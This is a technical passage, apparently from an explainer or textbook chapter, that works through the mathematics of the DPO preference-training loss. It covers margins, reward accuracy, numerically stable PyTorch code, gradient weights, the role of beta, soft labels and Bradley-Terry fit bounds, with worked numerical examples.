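The independence assumption can fail when several pairs come from a single ranking. Suppose an annotator ranks three responses with implicit rewards of 0.5, 0 and −0.7 in that order. The three resulting pairs have margins of 0.5, 0.7 and 1.2, and their losses add up to 1.14. Three independent comparisons could have produced a cycle, however, and a ranking cannot. Rafailov and colleagues derive a version of DPO for rankings from the Plackett-Luce model, which applies a softmax to all the responses to pick the best, and then another to the remaining ones to pick the next:

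$$\frac{e^{0.5}}{e^{0.5} + e^{0} + e^{-0.7}} \times \frac{e^{0}}{e^{0} + e^{-0.7}} = 0.524 \times 0.668 = 0.350$$

The loss for the ranking is −log 0.350 = 1.05. With only two responses, the formula reduces to the ordinary preference probability.

### The shape of the logistic loss

Substituting the definition of the sigmoid gives the loss as a function of the margin alone:

$$-\log \sigma(m) = \log\left(1 + e^{-m}\right)$$

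For large positive margins, e⁻ᵐ is small. Since log(1 + u) is close to u when u is small, the loss is approximately e⁻ᵐ, so each additional unit of margin divides it by about 2.7. At a margin of 5, the approximation gives 0.00674 and the exact loss is 0.00672. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows but never reaches zero, whereas the hinge loss is exactly zero beyond a threshold.

For large negative margins, we can take the factor e⁻ᵐ out of the logarithm:

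$$\log\left(1 + e^{-m}\right) = \log\left(e^{-m}\,(e^{m} + 1)\right) = -m + \log\left(1 + e^{m}\right)$$

The last term is now small. At a margin of −5 the loss is 5 + 0.007, and at −10 it is 10 + 0.00005, so the loss rises by nearly 1 for each unit the margin falls.

The last term is also the loss the pair would have if its label were reversed, so reversing a label changes the loss by exactly the margin. In the example, 1.463 − 0.263 = 1.2. The documentation of TensorFlow's *tf.nn.sigmoid_cross_entropy_with_logits* derives the same result for any label t and score x, as (1 − t)x + log(1 + e⁻ˣ).

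Burges and colleagues considered linear growth an advantage because they expected it to make training on noisy labels more robust than a quadratic cost would. But Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024) argue in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO penalizes some pairs severely, which makes it sensitive to mislabeled ones. Both can be right, because a linear penalty grows more slowly than a quadratic one but has no upper limit.

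Houliston and colleagues instead plot the loss against A, the policy's odds between the two responses divided by the reference model's odds. In the example, A is e¹², or about 163,000. The margin is β log A, so the loss is log(1 + A^{−β}). Their curve rises steeply as A approaches zero, partly because this axis compresses all negative margins into the interval between 0 and 1. The loss also depends heavily on β. If the odds have moved a thousandfold in the wrong direction, the loss is 1.1 at β = 0.1 and 3.5 at β = 0.5, compared with 0.69 at the start of training. At the usual setting of 0.1, the policy therefore has to move very far in the wrong direction before the loss becomes severe.

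### The classifier's decision and reward accuracy

A binary classifier normally picks the outcome with a probability above 0.5. The preference probability is above 0.5 exactly when the margin m is positive, so DPO's classifier is right about a pair when m > 0. *Reward accuracy* is the share of pairs with a positive margin. In a dataset with margins of 1.2, 2, −2 and 5, it is 75%. Hugging Face's trainer logs it as `rewards/accuracies`.

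Changing β while keeping the log-probabilities fixed changes the loss and the preference probability but not reward accuracy, because scaling the margin by a positive constant does not change its sign. Conventions for ties differ. Hugging Face counts a pair as correct only if the chosen response has the higher implicit reward, so reward accuracy is 0% when every margin is exactly zero, as at the first step. Wills and colleagues, who call the corresponding population quantity contextual preference accuracy, give ties half credit, which would make the accuracy 50%.

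Wills and colleagues also stress that a correct decision doesn't mean the policy favors the chosen response. Suppose the policy's log-odds in the example were −4 instead of +2. The reference model's log-odds are −10, so the margin would be 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 and the pair would count as correct. Yet the policy would still give the rejected response about 55 times the probability of the chosen one.

Training directly on accuracy would not work because its penalty, the 0-1 loss, is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. A small change in the policy usually leaves this loss unchanged, so the optimizer has no gradient to follow. Tang and colleagues describe the DPO loss as a convex approximation to the 0-1 loss. When they plot the two together, they divide DPO's logistic loss by log 2 so that it equals 1 at a margin of zero and never falls below the 0-1 loss.

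The average loss gives a lower bound on reward accuracy. Every pair with a margin of zero or less has a loss of at least 0.693, so the share of such pairs is at most the average loss divided by 0.693. An average loss of 0.1 means that reward accuracy is at least 85%. An average loss of 0.6 guarantees only 13%, which is hardly useful.

High reward accuracy does not limit how large the average loss can be. If 99 pairs have a margin of 2 and one has a margin of −100, reward accuracy is 99% but the average loss is 1.13, well above the 0.693 of a classifier that assigns every pair a probability of 0.5. If all 100 pairs have a margin of 0.1, reward accuracy is 100% but the average loss is 0.644, only slightly below 0.693.

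### Computing the loss in code

The following PyTorch code computes these quantities for the example, and then computes the loss a second time with the responses in random order:

```python
import torch
import torch.nn.functional as F

# summed log-probabilities, one entry per pair
pi_chosen, pi_rejected = torch.tensor([-55.0]), torch.tensor([-57.0])
ref_chosen, ref_rejected = torch.tensor([-60.0]), torch.tensor([-50.0])
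beta = 0.1

m = beta * ((pi_chosen - pi_rejected) - (ref_chosen - ref_rejected))  # 1.2
p = torch.sigmoid(m)                                                  # 0.769
loss = -F.logsigmoid(m).mean()                                        # 0.263
accuracy = (m > 0).float().mean()                                     # 1.0

# random order: t = 1 if the chosen response comes first
t = torch.randint(0, 2, m.shape).float()
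d = torch.where(t == 1, m, -m)
bce = F.binary_cross_entropy_with_logits(d, t)                        # 0.263
```

The last line gives 0.263 regardless of t. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a similar listing, but its `logits` variable, unlike Lambert's, already includes β, so it equals the margin, 1.2.

The documentation of PyTorch's *BCEWithLogitsLoss*, the class version of the function in the last line, has an example in which every label is 1 and every score is 1.5. The result is −log σ(1.5) = 0.20, the same as the DPO loss for a batch in which every pair has a margin of 1.5. The class has an optional weight for positive examples, meant for datasets in which one class is rare. Sorted pairs are all positive examples, so this weight would only multiply the loss by a constant.

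The code calls `logsigmoid` because computing `p` first and then taking its logarithm can fail. At a margin of −120, the correct loss is 120, but the preference probability is about 10⁻⁵². This is smaller than any positive number in 32-bit floating point, so it rounds to zero and its negative logarithm is infinite. One such pair makes the batch's average loss infinite. A margin this low would be unusual at β = 0.1, where it requires a log-ratio difference of −1,200, but in the 16-bit format float16 the probability already rounds to zero at a margin of about −17.

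Confident correct predictions cause a milder problem. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, the largest number below 1 is about 0.996. Preference probabilities above about 0.998 round to 1, so the two-step calculation gives a loss of exactly zero for margins above roughly 6.2.

Stable implementations avoid both problems by working with the score directly. With a label of 1, the formula in TensorFlow's documentation becomes

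$$\max(-m, 0) + \log\left(1 + e^{-|m|}\right)$$

The loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) for positive margins m, rearranged as −m + log(1 + eᵐ) for negative ones. The exponent is therefore never positive, so the exponential cannot overflow. At a margin of −120, the result is 120.

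## How strongly the loss corrects each pair

Training reduces the loss by gradient descent. At each step the optimizer computes how the loss changes with every parameter of the policy, then moves the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it. By the chain rule, this gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to the margin, times the gradient of the margin with respect to the parameters. The slope is

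$$\frac{d}{dm}\log\left(1 + e^{-m}\right) = -\frac{e^{-m}}{1 + e^{-m}} = -\sigma(-m) = -(1 - p)$$

where p = σ(m) is the preference probability. The reference model's log-probabilities are constants, so they drop out of the second factor:

$$\nabla_\theta m = \beta\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Multiplying the two gives the gradient for one pair:

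$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,(1 - p)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Gradient descent pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down. The factor 1 − p is the pair's *weight*. In the example it is 1 − 0.769 = 0.231, and multiplying by β = 0.1 gives the full coefficient, 0.0231. As a check, raising the chosen response's log-probability from −55 to −54 with the other values fixed increases the margin to 1.3 and lowers the loss by 0.0223. This is slightly less than 0.0231 because the slope flattens as the margin grows.

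The reference model affects only the weight. It changes how large the correction to a pair is, but not its direction.

This weight matches the formula in the main text of the paper by Rafailov and colleagues, but not the derivation in the appendix, which swaps the two responses and ends with a weight of σ(m). That weight would be 0.769 here and would grow as the policy improved.

### The weight as a residual

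In logistic regression, an example's *residual* is its label minus the predicted probability, and the gradient of its loss is the negative of the residual times the example's features. Sorted preference pairs list the preferred response first, so they all have the label 1 and the residual is 1 − p. If the example pair lists the rejected response first, its label is 0 and its residual is 0 − 0.231 = −0.231. The update then lowers the first response's score relative to the second, which raises the margin as much as it would in the sorted order.

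The gradient of the margin plays the role that features play in logistic regression. In a language model, this gradient changes as the parameters change, but *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) analyzes a simplified policy with fixed features. In that policy, each log-ratio is a weighted sum of the response's features, minus a term that depends only on the prompt. If δ is the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's, the loss gradient is −β(1 − p)δ, which is the gradient for logistic regression on feature differences with no intercept and with β as a scale.

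| Margin m | Preference probability p | Weight 1 − p | Coefficient at β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.0881 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.0500 |
| 1.2 | 0.769 | 0.231 | 0.0231 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0067 | 0.00067 |

Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. In a batch with one pair at each of these margins, the pair at −2 would have 54% of the total weight and the pair at 5 only 0.4%. The weight never exceeds 1, so a badly misordered pair, even a mislabeled one, counts at most twice as much as it did at the first step.

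*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) uses the coefficient β(1 − p) to measure how far training has saturated. It computes the coefficient for each pair before averaging because the sigmoid is not linear, so the average weight generally differs from the weight at the average margin. For example, two pairs with margins of 5 and −2 have an average weight (1 − p) of 0.444, but the weight at their average margin of 1.5 is only 0.182.

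### Equal pushes, unequal changes

In the example, the derivative of the loss is −0.0231 with respect to the chosen response's log-probability and +0.0231 with respect to the rejected one's. The pushes are equal and opposite, but the resulting changes usually aren't, because both log-probabilities depend on the same parameters. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derive what one small step does. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the two log-probabilities and η for the learning rate:

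$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx C\,\big(\lVert g_w \rVert^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx C\,\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \lVert g_l \rVert^2\big)$$

with C = ηβ(1 − p). The inner product g_w · g_l is large when a parameter change that raises one log-probability also raises the other. Suppose the squared norms are 4 and 9 and the inner product is 2. The chosen log-probability then rises by 2C and the rejected one falls by 7C. With an inner product above 4, the chosen response would lose probability as well.

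The log-ratio difference grows by C‖g_w − g_l‖², which is 9C here and is never negative, so a small enough gradient step on a single pair cannot lower that pair's margin. Yuan and colleagues find that the inner product increases as the two responses share more similar tokens.

Houliston and colleagues write the gradient of each log-probability as the gradient of the probability divided by the probability, and infer that updates are stronger for improbable responses. They are, but only up to a limit, because the gradient of the probability shrinks along with the probability. For a single token with probability q, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the network's raw score for that token is 1 − q, which is 0.1 for q = 0.9 and 0.99 for q = 0.01. As a rejected token becomes improbable, the push on its score therefore shrinks only if the weight of the pair does.

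Pairs also affect one another. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, show that the change in one pair's log-ratio difference is a sum over all the training pairs. Each training pair contributes its weight times the inner product of its margin gradient with the first pair's. If the first pair has a margin of 5, its own contribution is almost zero, so its margin depends mostly on the harder pairs. The margin rises if the harder pairs' gradients align with the first pair's and falls if they oppose it.

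### Beta's two effects

The coefficient β(1 − p) contains β twice, once as a multiplier and once inside p, because p depends on the margin, which is β times the log-ratio difference. This difference is measured in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. A margin of 1 corresponds to a difference of ten nats at β = 0.1 and two nats at β = 0.5.

| Log-ratio difference (nats) | Margin, β = 0.1 | Coefficient, β = 0.1 | Margin, β = 0.5 | Coefficient, β = 0.5 |
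| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −12 | −1.2 | 0.0769 | −6 | 0.499 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.0500 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.038 | 2.5 | 0.038 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 0.0231 | 6 | 0.0012 |

At the first step, the push is five times as strong with the larger β. The two values of β give equal pushes at about 5 nats, and at the example's 12 nats the push with the larger β is about one-nineteenth as strong. For any pair with a positive margin, raising β strengthens the push until the margin reaches about 1.28 and weakens it after that.

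In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the same pattern in SimPO, whose loss is also a negative log-sigmoid. They object to calling β a scaling factor, because a larger β strengthens the gradients of misordered pairs while filtering out pairs that are already well separated. They use this to explain win rates from earlier work on β-DPO, a method that adjusts β during training. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 43% to 33% on pairs with a small gap between the responses, but raised it from 7% to 31% on pairs with a large gap. The explanation fits, but β also weights the penalty for leaving the reference model, so win rates alone cannot show which role was responsible.

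Common optimizers cancel much of β's effect as a multiplier on the gradient. RMSprop, which Rafailov and colleagues used, and Adam both divide each parameter's gradient by a running measure of its recent size, so making every gradient five times larger hardly changes the step. These optimizers do not cancel β's effect on the relative weights of pairs. A pair with a margin of zero has about twice the weight of a pair with a margin of 12 nats when β is 0.1, and about 200 times the weight when β is 0.5.

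### Saturation over a training run

For one pair trained alone with very small steps of plain gradient descent, Xu and colleagues solve for the whole course of training. Measure time so that the log-ratio difference grows at the rate β(1 − p). Starting from a margin of zero, the solution is

$$m + e^{m} = 1 + \beta^2 t$$

The log-ratio difference reaches 5 nats sooner with β = 0.5 (t = 55) than with β = 0.1 (t = 115), but it reaches 12 nats later with β = 0.5 (t = 1,634) than with β = 0.1 (t = 352). Later in training, it keeps growing without limit, roughly as (1/β) log(β²t), but each further unit of margin takes nearly 2.7 times as long as the one before.

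Real runs follow this formula only loosely. When Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on math problems, the log-ratio difference reached 1,540 after 2,000 steps, and the logarithmic curve explained 85% of the variance. With their β of 0.1, that difference gives a margin of 154, at which a pair's own weight is about 10⁻⁶⁷. Gradient descent on an isolated pair would not get that far, so most of the growth must have come from something the formula leaves out, such as gradients from other pairs, large discrete steps or Adam's rescaling. Xu and colleagues treat Adam as a change in the speed of time and fit an effective β to each experiment, so their results support unbounded, slowing growth better than they support any particular rate.

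*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) studies policies with fixed features and parameters of limited size. It bounds the optimization error after t steps of gradient descent on n pairs by a multiple of (1/β)(1 − β/n)ᵗ, which shrinks faster for larger β at every stage. Early saturation, in which the weights approach zero, cannot occur here because the limit on parameter size also limits the margins.

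Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, tracked the weight in actual training runs and found that it decayed faster early on when β started higher. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with several values of β and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, with a correction for response length:

| β | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
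| DPO win rate (%) | 19.2 | 10.4 | 8.7 | 8.3 | 6.6 |

The model scored 6.8% before preference training, so the common default of β = 0.1 achieved very little here. Early saturation could be the cause, but a large β also keeps the policy close to the reference model, so the two will have similar scores.

Qu and colleagues' method adjusts β during training to hold the average margin near a target of about 0.4, where the weight is 0.40. Its win rate was 22.7%, against 19.2% for DPO at its best β. A higher weight does not necessarily mean a larger step, though. For the example pair, the method would settle at β = 0.4/12 = 0.033, which would raise the weight from 0.231 to 0.401 but lower the coefficient from 0.0231 to 0.0134. The method would give the larger coefficient later, at 50 nats, with 0.0032 compared with 0.00067 at a fixed β of 0.1.

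The size of the gradient also depends on the factor in brackets, which is the difference between the two log-probability gradients. In ordinary DPO, Qu and colleagues measured an average gradient norm of 30 over the first 83 steps and 90 over the rest of the run. Over the same period, the average of p(1 − p) fell from 0.250 to 0.237. If all pairs had the same positive margin, that would correspond to a drop in weight from about 0.5 to 0.39. The gradient norm tripled even as the weights fell, so the factor in brackets must have grown considerably.

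### Objectives without the weight

Replacing the weight with a constant makes the loss a straight line, −m times that constant, so the correction to a pair never weakens. In the idealized case of a single pair, if the coefficient stayed at 0.05, its starting value for β = 0.1, the log-ratio difference would reach 50 nats at t = 1,000 and 100 nats at t = 2,000. With the weight, it reaches those values at about t = 15,000 and t = 2.2 million.

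Rafailov and colleagues write that a naive version of DPO without the weight can make the language model degenerate. They refer to an appendix table with two summaries of Reddit posts, sampled at temperature 1.0, which both break down into repetitions of the word "when". The summaries came from a baseline called Unlikelihood, which maximizes the log-probability of the chosen response and minimizes that of the rejected one, with an optional coefficient α between 0 and 1 on the second term. At α = 1, its gradient is the DPO gradient with β(1 − p) replaced by 1. At smaller α, the rejected response's term is scaled down, so the objective is no longer DPO with only the weight removed. The table's caption does not give α.

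The samples show that an objective with a constant downward push can ruin a model's text, which fits the claim about the weight, but they don't come from a controlled comparison in which only the weight changed. Rafailov and colleagues blame the unconstrained minimization of the rejected response's likelihood. They included Unlikelihood in their simpler sentiment experiments but left it out of summarization and dialogue because its output there was mostly meaningless.

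As the rejected response becomes less likely, updates shrink much faster under supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response than under DPO. Xu and colleagues compare the two in a model with only two possible responses, where fine-tuning changes the log-odds in proportion to the rejected response's probability. If that probability is 0.0001, so is the factor. For DPO with β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives the two responses equal probability, the corresponding factor β(1 − p) is 0.028, nearly 300 times as large. This gap depends on β and disappears at β = 1, although Xu and colleagues present it as a difference in kind.

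In more recent experiments, Xu and colleagues kept the weight but varied the push on the rejected response by multiplying its log-ratio by a coefficient γ. Ordinary DPO has γ = 1, and γ = 0 removes the direct push on the rejected response. On math data, accuracy leveled off at 66% with γ = 0 and reached about 99% with γ = 0.25. On 50 harder examples, it was 91% at γ = 0.25, 97% at 0.5 and 87% at 0.75, while ordinary DPO ranged from 82% to 98% over three random seeds. Some downward push clearly helped in this setting, but results varied too much between seeds to tell how much is best.

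## Which probabilities the loss aims at, and when it cannot reach them

Annotators often disagree, so a dataset can contain the same two responses in both orders. Suppose ten annotators compare responses A and B, eight prefer A, and all ten records go into the training data. Let d be the implicit reward of A minus that of B. The preference margin is d in the eight records where A is chosen and −d in the other two, so raising d lowers the loss on eight records and raises it on two.

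If a is the share of annotators who prefer A, the expected loss on the pair is

$$a \log\left(1 + e^{-d}\right) + (1 - a)\log\left(1 + e^{d}\right)$$

The slope of this expression in d is σ(d) − a. It is negative while the predicted probability is below a and positive once it is above, so the loss is lowest when σ(d) = a, which means

$$d = \log\frac{a}{1-a}$$

The target margin is the log-odds of the annotators' preference. For a = 0.8, it is log 4 ≈ 1.386, slightly more than the example pair's margin of 1.2.

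The gradient weights give the same answer. With p = σ(d), each of the eight records pushes d up with weight 1 − p, and each of the other two pushes it down with weight p. The pushes balance when 8(1 − p) = 2p, which gives p = 0.8. Each record's gradient is still nonzero there, but the gradients sum to zero.

Wills and colleagues prove that, among all functions of a prompt and two responses, only the log-odds of the annotators' preferences minimize the expected loss. If every annotator prefers the same response, the log-odds are infinite and no finite margin is optimal. A pair with a single label also has no finite optimal margin if nothing else in the data constrains its margin.

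Developers rarely know *a* exactly. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) estimates it as the share of raters who prefer a response. With four raters and a true share of 0.8, this estimate has a standard error of 0.2, so it only roughly approximates the target for any one pair.

### Entropy and KL divergence

Binary cross-entropy splits into a part that depends only on the annotators and a part that depends on the model:

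$$\underbrace{-a\log a - (1-a)\log(1-a)}_{\text{entropy}} \;+\; \underbrace{a\log\frac{a}{p} + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-p}}_{\text{KL divergence from } a \text{ to } p}$$

The entropy measures how much the annotators disagree, and no amount of training can reduce it. The KL divergence is zero when p = a and positive otherwise. For a = 0.8 the entropy is 0.500, and the expected loss varies with the prediction as follows:

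| Predicted probability p | Margin | Expected loss | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.193 |
| 0.769 | 1.2 | 0.503 | 0.003 |
| 0.80 | 1.386 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 2.944 | 0.640 | 0.140 |
| 0.99 | 4.595 | 0.929 | 0.429 |

When 80% of labels favor one response, models that predict 0.8 and 0.95 both rank that response higher, but the average loss is 0.140 higher at 0.95 than at 0.8. Predicting 0.55 raises the loss by about the same amount. Predicting 0.99 gives a higher loss than predicting 0.5.

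Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, extend this split to a whole dataset. For each prompt and pair, they define ω as the probability that a record containing those two responses lists y as the chosen one. Their Theorem 5.2 covers any classifier whose log-odds are a difference of scores, which includes DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = C + Z\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,\{y,y'\})}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\omega(y \succ y' \mid x)\,\big\|\, p_\theta(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

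The expectation weights each pair by how often the dataset compares it, and C does not depend on the model. If no record pairs a response with itself, Z is 1 and C is the average entropy of the labels. When the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the policy can represent the right scores, the minimizer reproduces ω on almost every pair the dataset compares.

Pukdee and colleagues also identify a way of collecting data that guarantees Bradley-Terry preferences. Developers draw the chosen response from one distribution, p₊, and independently draw the rejected one from another, p₋. The score of a response is then log(p₊/p₋). This method closely resembles how the OLMo 3 developers produced the pairs that came from a large and a small Qwen model. If they applied no further filtering, the score of a response is the log of the ratio of its probability under the large model to its probability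 under the small one.

Suppose one response is three times as likely under the large model as under the small one, and another is half as likely. The odds that the large model wrote the first and the small model the second, rather than the other way round, are 3/0.5 = 6 to 1, so the target probability is 0.857. Long responses lead to much more extreme targets. If the large model's log-probability is higher by 0.1 per token over 300 tokens, the response has a score of 30. The target margin is 30 against a response that is equally likely under both models, and at β = 0.1 the log-ratio difference has to reach 300 nats. A perfect fit to such data would move the policy very far from the reference model.

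### What the target requires of the policy

Since the margin is β times the change in log-odds from the reference model to the policy, the target margin determines how far the policy has to move. Setting the margin equal to the log-odds of a, dividing by β and exponentiating gives Theorem 3.1 of Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*:

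$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\left(\frac{a}{1-a}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here π* is the policy that minimizes the loss, and a is the share of annotators who prefer y_w. The theorem assumes that a is the true share in the population, that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that optimization is perfect.

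If a fifth of annotators disagree with the preference (a = 0.8) and β = 0.1, the ratio of the two responses' probabilities has to change by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million. The change per token can be small because it is spread over whole responses. If the chosen response has 50 tokens and the rejected one 100, multiplying the probability of each chosen token by 1.10 and dividing that of each rejected token by 1.10 is enough.

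The reference model in the example gives the rejected response about 22,000 times the probability of the chosen one. If 80% of annotators prefer the chosen response, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 favors it by 48 to 1. At β = 0.5, the same 80% preference changes the reference model's ratio by a factor of only 4² = 16, so the optimal policy still gives the rejected response almost 1,400 times the probability of the chosen one.

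For this pair, the optimal policy ranks the chosen response first only if more than 73% of annotators prefer it at β = 0.1, or more than 99.3% at β = 0.5. Chen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a whole dataset to calculate an idealized ranking accuracy, the share of pairs that a perfectly optimized policy would rank correctly. On the validation set of AlpacaFarm, a preference dataset, this accuracy ranges from 90% to 100% for a DPO-trained Zephyr model, depending on β, and falls as low as 67% for Google's Gemma 7B IT. Actual models rank far fewer pairs correctly, so most of their ranking errors must have causes other than the optimum itself.

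### From excess loss to accuracy

When the average loss is close to its minimum, some of the classifier's decisions can still be wrong. Wills and colleagues limit how many with a calibration inequality, which bounds the error in decisions in terms of the error in the loss. They call the inequality a standard result for logistic loss and claim only its application to DPO as new.

The *excess loss* is the expected loss minus the lowest expected loss that any function of the prompt and the two responses could achieve, which is the average KL divergence. The best possible accuracy is below 100% when annotators disagree. On a pair with a = 0.8, a classifier that always sides with the majority agrees with 80% of annotators. The inequality is

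$$\text{best possible accuracy} - \text{accuracy} \;\le\; \sqrt{2 \times \text{excess loss}}$$

The proof starts with one pair for which a is above 0.5. If p is also above 0.5, the classifier makes the best decision and loses no accuracy. If p is below 0.5, it agrees with a share 1 − a of annotators instead of a, so it loses 2a − 1. This is at most 2(a − p), because p is below 0.5. By Pinsker's inequality, the gap between two probabilities is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so the loss of accuracy is at most the square root of twice the KL divergence. The same bound holds for the averages over a dataset, because an average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average.

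The bound guarantees accuracy within ten percentage points of the best possible only if the excess loss is at most 0.005, since √(2 × 0.005) = 0.1. This threshold could not be much higher and still hold in general. If annotators split 55 to 45 on every pair and the classifier predicts just under 0.5, the excess loss is 0.005 and accuracy is ten points below the best possible. But the bound is very loose for an overconfident classifier. Predicting 0.95 on pairs with a = 0.8 gives an excess loss of 0.140, for which the bound allows a shortfall of 53 points, although the actual shortfall is zero because the classifier picks the response most annotators prefer on every pair.

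The calibration inequality is most useful when annotators disagree. Suppose a = 0.8 on every pair and the average loss is 0.505. The simpler bound, which divides the average loss by log 2, guarantees a reward accuracy of only 27%. The calibration inequality guarantees about 70%, because it accounts for the loss of 0.500 that no classifier can avoid.

Developers seldom know the lowest average loss a model could achieve, because it depends on how much annotators disagree. An average loss of 0.55 could come from a nearly perfect classifier on contentious pairs or from a poor classifier on pairs where everybody agrees. Telling these cases apart requires an estimate of annotator disagreement, which a dataset with one label per pair does not directly provide.

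### Consistent preferences that no scores reproduce

So far we have assumed that some set of scores can produce the target probability for every pair. This assumption fails for cyclic preferences, but it can also fail for preferences with a clear order. Suppose that 70% of annotators prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer A to C. The order A, B, C fits all three majorities. These preferences even meet the condition that *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) calls strong transitivity, which requires the preference for A over C to be at least as strong as each of the other two.

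Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C. These are odds of 7 to 3, so under the Bradley-Terry model A's score must exceed B's by log(7/3) = 0.847, and B's score must exceed C's by the same amount. A's score then exceeds C's by 1.695, which implies that 84.5% of annotators prefer A to C.

If the dataset compares the three pairs equally often, the scores with the lowest loss are 0.576 for A, 0 for B and −0.576 for C. These scores give preference probabilities of 0.64 for A over B, 0.64 for B over C and 0.76 for A over C. None of the three is correct, but each response has the right average win rate. For example, A's average against the other two responses is 0.70, as in the data. The loss exceeds the entropy by 0.0084 per comparison, and a larger model would not reduce this gap.

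The best fit also depends on which pairs the developers choose to compare:

| Comparisons in the data | A over B | B over C | A over C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All pairs equally often | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| A and C ten times as often as the others | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| A and C never | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.845 |

In every row, 70% of annotators prefer the first response of each pair. If the Bradley-Terry model held exactly, all three rows would be the same. Chen, He and colleagues call this independence from sampling fragile because it relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption.

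Mixing different groups of annotators can easily produce preferences of this kind. Suppose half the annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, with scores of 2, 0 and −2 for A, B and C, and the other half click at random, which also fits the model, with equal scores. Averaged over both groups, 69% prefer A to B, 69% prefer B to C, and 74% prefer A to C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first two percentages would imply 83% for the last pair, so the mixture does not follow the model.

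### Triangle-curl

Wills and colleagues measure this failure by going around triangles of responses. Let f*(y, y′) be the log-odds that annotators prefer y to y′ for a given prompt. The *curl* of three responses is

$$f^*(y_1, y_2) + f^*(y_2, y_3) + f^*(y_3, y_1)$$

If f* is a difference of scores, each score appears in the curl once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the curl is zero. In the example, the curl is 0.847 + 0.847 − 0.847 = 0.847. In a cycle where 70% prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, the curl is three times as large, at 2.54. The loss for this cycle is lowest when all three scores are equal, so the classifier predicts 0.5 for every comparison, with an excess loss of 0.082 per comparison.

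The *triangle-curl*, I(f*), is the average of the squared curl over prompts and over three responses drawn independently from the same distribution. It is zero exactly when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, apart from cases with probability zero. For a class S of scoring functions, Wills and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{\delta^2}{6}\, I(f^*) \;\le\; \inf_{s \in S}\,\text{excess loss} \;\le\; \frac{1}{8}\inf_{s \in S}\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\Delta_s - \Delta_{s^*}\big)^2\Big] + \frac{1}{24}\, I(f^*)$$

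Here Δ_s is the difference between the scores of two responses under s, and inf denotes the lowest value that functions in S can reach or approach. The function s* scores each response by its average log-odds against a randomly drawn one. Its score differences have the smallest mean squared distance from f* that any scoring function can achieve. The first term on the right is therefore the error from limiting the scores to S, and the second is the error that remains even without that limit.

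We can check the bounds on the three-response example by drawing responses uniformly at random. Three independent draws are all different with probability 2/9, and the curl is zero otherwise, so I(f*) is 2/9 × 0.847² = 0.160. With unlimited scores, the upper bound is 0.0066. The actual minimum is 0.0056, which is lower than the earlier 0.0084 because a third of the random pairs contain the same response twice and add no excess loss.

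The lower bound needs the extra assumption that all the true probabilities and all the probabilities the scores can produce lie between δ and 1 − δ. In the example, the bound is 0.0011 with δ = 0.2. If preferences on some pairs are nearly unanimous, δ has to be small and the bound becomes weak. At δ = 0.01, it is only I(f*)/60,000.

Both bounds assume that the two responses in each pair are independent draws from one distribution, which excludes pairs that take one response from a large model and the other from a small one. They also assume that swapping the responses does not change annotators' preferences, and that the log-odds are finite with a finite mean square, so annotators cannot be unanimous on any appreciable share of pairs. For scores computed by ReLU networks, a standard type of neural network, Wills and colleagues show that enlarging the network can make the first term of the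 upper bound as small as desired, if s* is smooth enough. Enlarging the network does not change the triangle-curl term.

Limited data adds a further error. The paper's finite-sample bound has one term that grows with the flexibility of the network and another that depends only on the number of pairs, the range of the scores and the desired confidence. For 60,000 pairs, scores between −1 and 1, and 95% confidence, the second term is 0.024, nearly five times the excess loss that guarantees accuracy within ten points of the best. Reducing it to 0.005 would take about 1.3 million pairs. The bound covers the worst case, so the actual error could be far smaller.

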